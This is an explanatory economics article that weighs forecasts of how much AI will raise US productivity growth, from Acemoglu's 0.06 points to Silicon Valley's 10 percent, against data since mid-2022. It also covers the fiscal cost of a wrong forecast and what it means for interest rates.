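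Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was about 0.06 percentage points a year. BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* puts most private-sector forecasts at 0.1 to 0.3 points. Adhikari compared Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data, which was around 1 point. Furman expects total growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and rejects the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026) reports that the White House expects 2.9 percent but does not attribute all of the increase to AI.

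The table adds each estimate of AI's effect to the old productivity growth rate of 1.5 percent a year and compares the result with growth since mid-2022. Growth averaged 2.2 percent over those seventeen quarters, but the data are noisy enough to be compatible with a true trend from about 0.3 to 4.1 percent.

| Forecast | Implied productivity growth a year | Compatible with the data since mid-2022? |
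|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1.6% | Yes |
| Most private-sector forecasts | 1.6 to 1.8% | Yes |
| Estimate from Anthropic's usage data | About 2.5% | Yes |
| Furman | About 2.5% | Yes |
| White House | 2.9% | Yes |
| Silicon Valley's hopes | 10% | No |

If quarterly growth were as steady as it was around 2000, the range would narrow to 1.0 to 3.4 percent, but the answers in the table would not change. The data rule out only explosive growth, and only up to now. Someone who expects 10 percent growth to begin in 2028 could still be right, but that forecast is the easiest to test because such growth would be visible within a few months of starting.

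Choosing between Acemoglu and Furman will take much longer. A gap of 0.9 points takes 8 to 20 years to detect, depending on how much the figures fluctuate. Distinguishing Acemoglu's estimate from the typical private forecast would take centuries of national data, so that choice will have to be based on studies of tasks and companies. Even a clear rise to 2.5 percent would not prove that AI had caused it.

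Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon will settle a narrower disagreement sooner. geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that they have bet on whether productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. It has averaged about 2.1 percent so far, so Brynjolfsson will win if it averages more than about 1.2 percent from now on. He could therefore win even if growth falls below its 2010s rate, and the result would provide very little evidence about AI because hardly any company used it in the first three years of the bet.

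### What a wrong verdict would cost

Governments have to choose a productivity forecast now because they need one to estimate tax revenue. The Congressional Budget Office calculates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth alters federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck uses this rule to estimate the cost of mistaking a temporary rise for a permanent one. If half of the recent slowdown in hours reverses as companies return to normal hiring, the cost is about $1.1 trillion. His figure of $2.2 trillion assumes that all of it reverses, which corresponds to overestimating productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

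A government loses that much only if it has counted on the faster growth. The Budget Office has hardly done so. Its forecast now includes a gain from AI, but American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* puts the office's long-run assumption for productivity growth at 1.4 percent a year, close to the old rate. The White House budget assumes 2.9 percent. By the Budget Office's rule, that 1.5-point difference is worth about $4.5 trillion over ten years. But the White House also expects almost no growth in the labor force, so the two forecasts for total output differ by only 1.2 points a year. That suggests a cost of roughly $3.6 trillion if the White House is wrong and the Budget Office is right.

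Too much caution can also do harm. If productivity is growing faster, a government that assumes otherwise may raise taxes or cut services more than it needs to, and a central bank may keep interest rates too high. Alan Greenspan's committee faced this choice in the 1990s and rightly waited to raise rates. Mihov told Feng that the current Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh, would be too optimistic if he cut rates in the hope of an AI miracle.

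Greenspan had better evidence for his view, because inflation stayed low while pay and profits were strong. In 2026 inflation is above the Federal Reserve's target, so nobody can repeat his argument. That does not show that productivity is weak, because Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has pushed up prices, including those of memory chips.

The third-quarter fall in labor costs is not an independent check on the 3.6 percent productivity figure. Newsroom America reports that the labor cost of each unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, but statisticians calculate that cost by dividing hourly pay by output per hour. If they have overestimated productivity, they have also underestimated labor costs by the same amount.
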